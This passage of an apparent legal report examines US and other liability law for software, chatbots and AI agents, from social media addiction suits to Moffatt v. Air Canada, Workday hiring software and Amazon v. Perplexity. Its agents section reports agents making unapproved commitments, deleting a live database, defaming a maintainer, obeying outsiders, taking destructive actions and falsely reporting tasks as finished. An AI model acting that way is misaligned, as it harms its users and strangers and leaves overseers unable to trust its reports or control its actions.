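A month earlier, a state judge in Los Angeles had considered the same platforms and the same Restatement definition and ruled that the platforms were not products. She reasoned that product liability developed around identical goods from distant factories, while these platforms adapt to each user and deal with users directly. She compared applying product liability to them to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She let the families continue under negligence law, which she considered more flexible.

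SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that she confused the output with the product, because the software is the same for everyone even though the posts differ. The article also describes a conflicting decision in *Neville v. Snap*, where parents blamed Snapchat for the deaths of children who had bought fentanyl through it. The judge in that case called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. California judges have also disagreed with a federal court over whether the Uber app is a product.

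The Los Angeles cases reached a jury first. TikTok and Snap settled with the first plaintiff, known as K.G.M., shortly before the trial (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable to her (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). She was 20 and said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She won $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The judge had removed the product claims, so the jury decided only negligence.

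In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the social media addiction verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to end the federal cases early under Section 230. On 10 August 2026 the judges said they could not yet hear the appeal, which should normally wait until after a trial. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court reasoned that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026) counts about 2,400 federal suits that can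 now go ahead, and about 3,300 more in the California state proceeding.

### A chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The company argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

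Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue in an order of 21 May 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). She noted that courts were divided over whether online platforms are products, and she relied partly on a 2022 Florida trial ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. Garcia complained about what the characters had said and how the company had built the app, alleging, for example, that it did not check users' ages and gave the characters human mannerisms. Conway treated the app as a product only for the design complaints. She accepted that the conversations may have harmed Sewell directly, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

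That reasoning can be challenged, because almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot results from some design decision, so a lawyer can usually restate a complaint about words as a complaint about design. Sneed would probably have been wary of it. But the publisher in *Winter* had only printed someone else's text. A chatbot's words come from the company's own system, so the victim has no independent author to blame instead. For the same reason, Section 230 is a weaker defence for a chatbot's maker than for Facebook.

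Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped to build its models into the app.

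The ruling was preliminary. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she could have changed her mind on speech after hearing evidence. But on 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or ask her to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available (ABC 17 News). Garcia's claim delay was just under two years, which is short for an American death claim with a disputed legal basis. The settlement ended the best chance so far of an appeal ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

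Similar suits against OpenAI are newer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company in San Francisco for product liability and negligence. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use. Other families sued OpenAI that November. None of these suits appears to have produced a verdict or an appeal ruling yet.

Congress could settle the question. In September 2025, Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee about her son's death. Two weeks later, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and unpassed bills will lapse in January 2027.

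| Decision | Kind | On whether software is a product | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Winter*, 1991 | Appeal ruling | Ideas in a book are not; software might be | Federal courts in the West, except on software |
| Restatement, 1998 | Not a court | Possibly, by analogy | Nobody, unless a court adopts it |
| *Lemmon*, 2021 | Appeal ruling | Not decided | Federal courts in the West, on Section 230 |
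| Los Angeles, October 2023 | Trial-level | Social media platforms are not | Nobody beyond the case |
| Oakland, November 2023 | Trial-level | Some features are | Nobody beyond the case |
| *Garcia*, May 2025 | Trial-level | A chatbot app is, for design claims | Nobody beyond the case |
| K.G.M., March 2026 | Verdict | Not before the jury | Only the parties |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | Appeal ruling | Not decided | Federal courts in the West, on when to appeal |

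### One program, three losses

Whether software counts as a product matters more for some losses than for others. Suppose a plant nursery pays $3,000 a year for an AI program to run its greenhouses, keep its customer records and advise on what to buy. When the owner installed the program, she agreed in the licence to take it "as is", not to rely on its advice, to give up claims for lost data and lost profits, and to limit the developer's total liability to one year's fees.

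Three things go wrong in one winter. A faulty update closes the greenhouse vents while a gas heater is running, and a visiting delivery driver suffers brain damage from carbon monoxide. The program then deletes the customer records during a routine clean-up, and the nursery spends $80,000 rebuilding them. Finally, the program wrongly predicts high demand for olive trees, and the nursery loses $70,000 on trees it can't sell.

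The driver has the best claim. He never accepted the licence, so its terms do not bind him, and he was physically injured, so the limits on pure economic loss do not apply. The program failed at a physical task, like a faulty compass, so he does not have to argue about ideas or speech. If the court calls the program a product, he can sue over the defect in the update. If the court calls it a service because the nursery subscribed to it online, he has to prove that the developer tested the update carelessly, which is harder, but he still has a realistic chance.

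Whether the program is a product or a service would matter more if the gas had injured the owner. Under the 1998 Restatement, sellers cannot use contract terms to escape product liability for injuries caused by new products. If the program were a service, the developer could at least argue that the owner had signed her claim away.

The lost records are different because most states apply an economic loss rule. Under this rule, product liability covers injury and damage to other property, but not a product that only fails or costs its buyer money. For those losses, the buyer has to rely on the contract. The Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in 1986, in *East River v. Transamerica Delaval*, a dispute over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The rule can also bar claims over software. In 2018 a federal judge rejected product claims by Colorado owners of Ford cars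 with a faulty touchscreen system because of that state's rule.

The nursery would argue that its records were separate property, which the program destroyed. But a federal appeals court held in 2003, in an insurance dispute, that computer data is not tangible property, and the developer could add that the records were part of the service the nursery had bought. If the claim fails, the nursery can recover only under the contract. Commercial law implies some warranties when a business sells goods, and some courts treat software as goods for this purpose, but a seller can usually disclaim these warranties in conspicuous wording. The nursery would probably get no more than $3,000.

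Courts enforce such limits even when the developer knew about the fault. In *Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in Timberline's bidding program made a building company's bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already found the bug and corrected it for some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited the builder's compensation to the price of the software, and its ruling binds the state's other courts.

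The nursery's claim over the olive trees is its weakest. A product claim would fail because the loss is purely financial, and it might also fail because a forecast is an idea. Sneed's opinion in *Winter* cites an earlier ruling that investors could not recover losses from relying on inaccurate financial publications. Kaner explains that courts protect publishers in this way, even when someone is injured, because liability for an independent author's mistakes would raise the price of newspapers and books and make it harder for unpopular writers to get published.

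The nursery could reasonably reply that the program gave tailored advice to one paying customer, which makes it more like a careless consultant than a newspaper. Some states allow claims for careless advice given to a known client for a business decision. But the owner had agreed not to rely on the advice, and the limit on liability would also apply. She would probably need evidence of fraud, or in some states gross negligence, to recover more than the limit. If the program had instead promised a refund to one of the nursery's customers, the customer's claim would depend on contract and agency law.

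| Loss | Does it help if the program is a product? | What blocks the claim | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's brain injury | Yes | Nothing, if he proves a defect or carelessness | Full damages |
| Customer records, $80,000 | Very little | Economic loss rule, then the licence | $3,000 at most |
| Olive trees, $70,000 | No | Economic loss rule, free-speech cases, then the licence | Nothing, or $3,000 at most |

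The long dispute over the label therefore leaves business customers with a fairly clear answer. At least since *Mortenson*, an American lawyer could have told the nursery to expect almost nothing for its lost money. The position is less certain for someone who never accepted a licence and has lost only money. The licence doesn't bind that person, but courts are still generally reluctant to compensate pure economic loss. A California appeal court considered a version of this problem in social media cases in November 2026. According to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, it refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health brought by four school districts, which were not themselves the injured users.

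### Steady progress or 35 years without an answer

Some lawyers see the history as a success for judge-made law. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practitioners, describes courts extending their focus on function and design from social media to AI chatbots. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing legal frameworks are flexible enough to handle AI harms without new doctrine. The rulings give this view some support, since judges in different states now ask whether the harm came from the design or from someone's ideas, a distinction that Sneed drew in 1991. Strict product liability itself developed slowly. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court proposed it in a separate opinion in 1944, and his court adopted it only in 1963.

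But nearly all the progress consists of trial judges declining to dismiss cases. Goldman warned after the Character.AI order that such early victories might offer "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). Two judges in the same state reached opposite conclusions about the same platforms within about a month, and more than three years later no higher court has resolved the conflict. No state supreme court appears to have decided whether an app or an AI system is a product. The precedent delay is over 35 years counted from *Winter*, and longer counted from the first programs sold to the public. For chatbots, it is over four years counted from ChatGPT's release.

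The pessimists are right about the "product" label, but it has mattered less to injured people than one might expect from the argument over it. K.G.M. won without it. Negligence may work less well for the delivery driver than for a plaintiff who accuses a company of deliberately designing its platform to hold children's attention, because the developer in the driver's case may have had no warning of the fault. Judges created strict liability for victims like the driver.

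The K.G.M. appeal may produce California's first binding ruling on how Section 230 applies to addictive design. The court is less likely to decide whether the platforms are products, because the jury never considered that claim and K.G.M. won and so has little reason to raise it.

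## Chatbots, trading programs and hiring software: old rules applied to software agents

If the plant nursery's AI program had promised a customer a refund for a dead olive tree, she would have a much stronger claim than the nursery had against the developer, because she could sue the business that let the program answer its mail. Courts have handled such disputes with contract law, agency law and decades-old statutes. These cases are the best evidence that liability law adapts smoothly.

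### Contracts that nobody read

A contract normally requires two parties to agree. Lawyers were therefore uneasy about computers that sent orders to other computers, because a deal could be made without anyone at either company knowing of it. Companies were trading this way by June 1990, when a legal journal published a model agreement for them.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) removed doubt about whether software can form contracts. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one, as when someone buys a book from a website.

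The act calls such a program an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. The official comments give the example of a company computer that issues a purchase order when stock runs low. The order counts as the company's own, just as if an employee had typed it. The drafters reasoned that "the tool has no independent volition of its own".

Whether the law treats a program as a tool or an agent matters when something goes wrong. Under agency law, an employer must honour an employee's deal if the employee had authority to make it, or if the employer gave the other side reason to think so. If a junior clerk agrees to sell the company's headquarters, the company can refuse to complete the sale, and the buyer may have a claim against the clerk. A program has no money and can't be sued, so if its owner could disown its acts, the other side would have no one to claim from. Treating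 the program as a tool avoids this problem because the owner can't argue that it exceeded its authority.

California was the first state to enact the uniform act, according to the American Corporate Counsel Association (2001). Every other state except New York has since followed, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York reaches much the same result through its own statute and a federal act of 2000. California's version took effect at the start of 2000, so the statute delay was at least nine and a half years. The wait probably hurt few people, because companies that wanted to trade by computer could first sign an ordinary contract agreeing to honour the messages.

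The act gives less help when a program does something its owner did not want. It protects people from their own mistakes, but not from errors by the program. For example, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into an order form can cancel the order if the website gave no chance to correct the number. The buyer must report the error promptly, return the goods and have had no benefit from them. The website can't exclude this right in its terms.

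Suppose a faulty sensor makes a bakery's program order 1,000 sacks of flour instead of 100. The order is legally the bakery's own, and the bakery has to pay unless the general law of mistake releases it. American courts release a mistaken party mainly when the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A clerk at the flour mill would surely wonder why a small bakery wanted ten times its usual amount. But if the mill's own program accepts the order without a clerk seeing it, the act does not specify whose knowledge counts instead.

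### Thirteen trades at midnight

Singapore's highest court had to answer that question in a dispute over cryptocurrency. Quoine ran an exchange where traders swapped bitcoin for ether, and was itself by far the biggest source of offers on it. Its program posted offers based on prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped posting. The list of offers slowly emptied over the next six days.

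Around midnight on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining offers that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to quote 10 bitcoin per ether if it found too few offers to work from. The customers therefore paid about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin, which were then worth roughly $3.7 million. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and B2C2 sued.

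Quoine argued that the trades were not valid contracts because the two customers were mistaken. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known but behaved unconscionably. In December 2017 the trial judge, Simon Thorley, refused to decide the case without a full trial (Singapore International Commercial Court, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017)). After the trial he found that Quoine had broken its contract, and four of the five appeal judges agreed (Singapore Court of Appeal, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020)).

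The majority held that the programs had formed contracts even though nobody on either side knew of them. They relied on an English ruling of 2007 about insurance software, which drew on a 1971 case about the ticket machine in a car park. They also held that nobody had been mistaken about the price, because both programs had done what their owners designed them to do. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep working.

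In case that was wrong, the majority also considered what B2C2 knew. They decided that the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from when the program is written until the contract is formed. It also counts if the programmer, or someone else running the program, learns of a mistake in that period and lets the program continue in order to profit. The court therefore asked whether Boonen had chosen his price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it and intending to take advantage of that. The evidence was that he had not. He wanted the program to keep running when offers were scarce, had already lowered the fallback price twice, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it.

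Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the majority's approach left out what matters most in an ordinary case of mistake, which is how the deal looked in the circumstances at the time. He would have asked what Boonen would have thought if he had known what was happening. The answer was clear from the email B2C2 sent Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody else had yet acquired the bitcoin, so the court could undo the trades without harming an outsider.

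The majority replied that the traders had chosen a system with no last look before a deal, and that a court should not add one afterwards. Mance's test is closer to what most people would think fair between B2C2 and the two customers. But the result was less harsh than it sounds, because B2C2's claim was against Quoine, whose forgotten update had caused the trouble. Thorley had also refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin themselves, because their price had risen so much, and the appeal court rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine held them on trust.

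The appeal ruling came on 24 February 2020, two years and ten months after the trades, and the amount of damages had not yet been set. Boonen had programmed the fallback price by about June 2016, so the precedent delay for this program was about three years and eight months. The judgment quotes a 2009 study of computerised currency trading, so the delay for automated trading in general was more than ten years. Singapore's other courts must follow the ruling, and English or American judges may consult it if they find it persuasive.

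### An airline and its chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not give reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for about three months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not offer a refund.

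Moffatt claimed C$880 from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Neither side used a lawyer, and there was no oral hearing. The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. A claim of that kind failed in the Key Largo case because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said, whereas Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and had a screenshot of its answer.

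In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal person. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

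On 14 February 2024, 15 months after the first booking, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees. The tribunal seems to have added the two fares incorrectly, which cost Moffatt C$10.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a better-prepared defendant might win a similar case. Air Canada cited its contract terms but never supplied a copy, so the tribunal did not consider whether they would have protected it. A customer must also have relied on the chatbot reasonably, which would be hard to show if the offer was implausible, such as a one-dollar flight to Toronto.

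Still, the lack of a binding precedent on chatbots did not matter much here, because the law was clear before the dispute began. Before the decision, a competent lawyer could have told Moffatt to keep the screenshot and sue the airline for a careless false statement.

### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Workday, a Californian company, sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023, alleging that its AI tools had repeatedly rejected him because of his race, age and disability. American discrimination statutes mainly regulate employers, and the jobs he had applied for were with Workday's customers.

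Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him file a new one. In July 2024 she allowed most of the new claims to go ahead because the statutes also cover an employer's agents. Workday was such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it the job of screening out applicants, which their own staff had traditionally done. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet or an email program, which takes no part in the decision.

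Lin applied agency law differently from the uniform act, which makes a program's deals the acts of its owner. In *Mobley* the agent is the vendor, a company that has money and that an applicant can sue directly. The ruling therefore makes it harder for an employer and a software company to each tell a rejected applicant that the other is responsible. It came about 17 months after the first complaint and needed no new legislation, since the age discrimination statute dates from 1967.

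On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must join individually (Holland & Knight, 2025). It covers applicants aged 40 and over who, since 24 September 2020, applied through Workday's platform and were denied a recommendation (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). That may include millions of people, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). They had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Wiggins Childs, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, 2026). The certification is preliminary, and Workday can contest it again after the two sides exchange evidence.

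Progress since then has been slow and uneven. In January 2026 Lin accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of unreasonable delay, which they disputed (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)). In March she ruled that the 1967 act lets job applicants, not only employees, sue over a practice that disadvantages older people even if no one intended to discriminate, HR Dive reported. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held the opposite. The federal agency that enforces job discrimination law supported Mobley in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop relying on claims that don't require intent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

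In June, Lin let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She also revived the disability claim of a woman who says the software screened her out over employment gaps linked to medical leave and treatment, but dismissed a race claim based on unintended effects (HR Dive).

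The most consequential ruling of that summer may be that Workday did not have to hand over its data from testing the tools for bias, because attorney-client privilege protected them (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The accountant in Lyon who suspected a recruitment program would want the same kind of data. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age question to the Ninth Circuit early, so a binding answer will have to wait. Workday denies that the software discriminated against anyone, and no court has yet found that it did.

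### Why these disputes moved faster

| | *Quoine* | *Moffatt* | *Mobley* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program in use by | June 2016 | November 2022 | September 2020 |
| Dispute began | April 2017 | November 2022 | Lawsuit in February 2023 |
| Main decision | February 2020 | February 2024 | July 2024, on who can be sued; case pending |
| At stake | 3,092 bitcoin | C$880 | No sum fixed; perhaps millions of applicants |
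| Court | Singapore's highest | Small-claims tribunal | Federal trial court |
| Who must follow it | Singapore's courts | Only the parties | Only the parties |
| Claim delay | Over 2 years 10 months | 15 months | Over 6 years 2 months for the oldest rejections |
| Precedent delay | 3 years 8 months for this program; over 10 years for automated trading | Over 4 years, still running | Over 6 years, still running |

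The software cases should be compared with vehicle cases that a court decided, not with those that settled. The quickest Tesla case to reach a verdict took three years and nine months. *Quoine* went through a trial and an appeal in less time, and Moffatt got an order in a third of the time the Tesla case took.

One reason is that the parties already had a relationship. Moffatt had bought a ticket from Air Canada, and B2C2 had accepted Quoine's terms, so it was clear whom to sue and that the defendant had obligations to the claimant. Written records also settled the main facts. Moffatt had a screenshot and the exchange had a log, whereas the Key Largo plaintiffs needed an outside researcher to recover the data from the car. *Mobley* has been slower partly because Workday holds the relevant records, as Waymo would in a case about one of its cars.

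These claims also avoided the question of how good the software should have been, which makes product cases so expensive. In *Quoine* both sides accepted that the trading programs had worked as intended. In *Moffatt* the correct answer was on the airline's own website, so nobody needed an expert to show that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Contract and misrepresentation cases mostly depend on what one side told or promised the other, which a judge can read. The claim in *Moffatt* was small enough for a cheap tribunal, and the sum in *Quoine* was large enough that the parties could afford to appeal. Mobley's claim was neither small nor simple, but he could rely on a statute that already prohibited what he alleged.

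Three cases are a small sample, and they may make the law look more accessible than it is. Moffatt saved a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months and then pursued a claim for another year, for about C$650. Most people would probably have given up, and clear law doesn't help customers who don't pursue a claim.

### Learning programs and strangers

The programs in these cases were also fairly simple, or at least did narrow jobs. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, and the Singapore judges tied their rule to that fact. They could ask why Boonen had chosen a price of 10 bitcoin. If a program had learned from data to post such a price, nobody would have chosen it, and the court would learn little from the programmer's state of mind. Thorley expected the law to develop when programs could be said to have a mind of their own. Mance's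 test would be easier to extend, because it depends on how the deal would look to a person who saw it, regardless of how the program arrived at the price.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before the public release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably simpler than those of 2026. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the airline would be responsible for its website either way. But the finding of carelessness might depend on the type of program, because the airline could more easily have checked a fixed set of answers than everything a language model might produce. In their comments, the uniform act's drafters allowed for programs that "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

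A more serious limit is that none of these decisions concerns a stranger to the defendant. Moffatt was a customer, and B2C2 had a contract with the exchange. Mobley comes closest, since he had not chosen to deal with Workday, but he submitted applications through its software and a statute protects applicants. If Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told travellers that a small hotel near Toronto airport had closed, and the hotel had lost a month of bookings, the hotel would have had no contract with the airline and would not have relied on the chatbot. Its loss would be purely financial, so a negligence claim would probably fail. It could claim for a damaging falsehood, but would normally have to prove malice, which is difficult when a program made the false statement and nobody at the airline knew about it.

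## AI agents since 2025: wide use without settled rules

The hotel near Toronto airport would have lost money because a chatbot gave travellers false information. AI agents can harm strangers more directly, because they log in to other companies' systems, send messages and delete files. They became a consumer product in 2025, and courts and legislatures have so far answered only narrow questions about who is liable when one causes harm.

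### When agents reached the public

This report dates the deployment of AI agents from 23 January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator to American subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator used a web browser to do tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. It planned its own steps but handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. Hobbyists could run an experimental agent called Auto-GPT from March 2023, but it seldom finished a task. Counting from then would add almost two years to the delays below.

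Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and runs software on the user's computer, in February 2025. In July the start-up Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop while logged in as the user. By early 2026 people were also running OpenClaw, a free program that can work with little supervision. Yao (2026) describes in *Acting with AI* how OpenClaw starts up at scheduled intervals, keeps information from earlier sessions and sends messages for its user on WhatsApp and Slack.

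Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported. That is the best available figure for public use, though some account holders may have tried Muse once and stopped. Counts of agents are less reliable because one person can register many. Moltbook, a social network for agents, gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks.

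### Losses to users, firms and strangers

An agent's user is often the first to lose money. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

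American law treats a program as its owner's tool, so the sponsorship deal would probably count as Heyneman's own. He could argue that the other side should have realised that nobody had approved it. The terms he had accepted would be an obstacle to a claim against the agent's developer. Banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, but American rules on electronic transfers generally make an exception for payments by someone the customer gave access to. It is unclear how those rules apply to an agent.

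A firm that deploys an agent can lose money in the same way. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted an investor's live database during a freeze on changes, although he restored the data. Like the plant nursery, such a firm has a licence that caps what the developer owes. It also has to answer to its own customers, as Air Canada did in *Moffatt*.

Third parties harmed by an agent have not accepted its licence terms, but they often have no obvious claim either. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs and blog about its work. The maintainer could sue for defamation, but he would have to identify the operator and prove they were at fault for a post they reportedly had not reviewed.

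In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, with email accounts and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. One agent disabled its own email program because it had no tool for deleting a confidential message. Others reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not.

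The experiment cannot show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for them and had removed safeguards that a commercial product might have. It does suggest two difficulties for courts. An agent's report of what it did may be false, so a victim needs the underlying logs. If an agent obeys an outsider, its owner can argue that someone else gave the order.

### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

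California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a company sued over an agent's act might argue that neither the developer nor the user told the agent to do it, so the agent's independent choice broke the causal chain between their conduct and the loss.

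The rule covers both the company that built an agent and the shop that used it, but it doesn't make either liable. The victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or another recognised wrong, and show that it caused the loss. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else.

A developer that can't argue "the agent did it on its own" can still argue that the particular act was not foreseeable. The outcome depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk. The victim will probably lose if the court asks whether anyone could foresee that the agent would agree to sponsor a conference in Davos, but it is plainly foreseeable that an agent with permission to negotiate might exceed its instructions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, favour the broader description, because courts have long required only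 that the kind of harm be foreseeable, and published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind well known. Yao accepts that the broader description helps to establish a duty of care, but thinks it cannot be used to divide the blame between user and developer.

AB 316 may also have barred a defense that no court had accepted. Air Canada lost a similar argument about its chatbot in 2024, even without a statute. The act probably saves claimants some argument early in a case. It took effect about 11 months after Operator's release but does not settle who is liable, so the statute delay for AI agents has passed 22 months and continues.

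### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeal ruling on an AI agent came from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. When a user asks Comet for a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next steps. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents could not use its store. Comet used the store anyway, and it did not send the short text that an agent can use to identify itself to a website. That text would have let Amazon block it.

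Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over its AI agent's access to Amazon's store, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. It sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1984 anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. Both are mainly criminal laws, but victims can also sue under them. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier called the question close, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the store. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on a ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The order never took effect because the appeal court paused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

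In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit had to decide who was using Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity was, since its servers directed an agent that worked autonomously. Perplexity compared Comet to an Apple browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout, and argued that the software had no intent apart from the user's. On 4 August, three judges agreed with Perplexity and lifted the order. The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally gains access to a computer, which means a person, and the judges called the agent "a tool, not a person". Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so the user had gained access. The judges added that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

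AB 316 forbids defendants to argue that an AI acted alone. Perplexity won with almost the opposite argument, that the user had acted through the agent, and AB 316 leaves a defendant free to blame the user. Treating the program as a tool can therefore help or hurt a victim. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, it stops an owner from disowning a deal. In Amazon's case it protected the developer, and in a later case it could make the user liable for whatever the agent did in the account.

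The judges cautioned against reading that much into their opinion. They wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its agent does. They also noted that on other facts a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may protect AI developers. That protection would cover only claims under the two anti-hacking laws.

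Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The judges had pointed out in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms of service, and Amazon turned to contract law. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The case is apparently still pending before Chesney.

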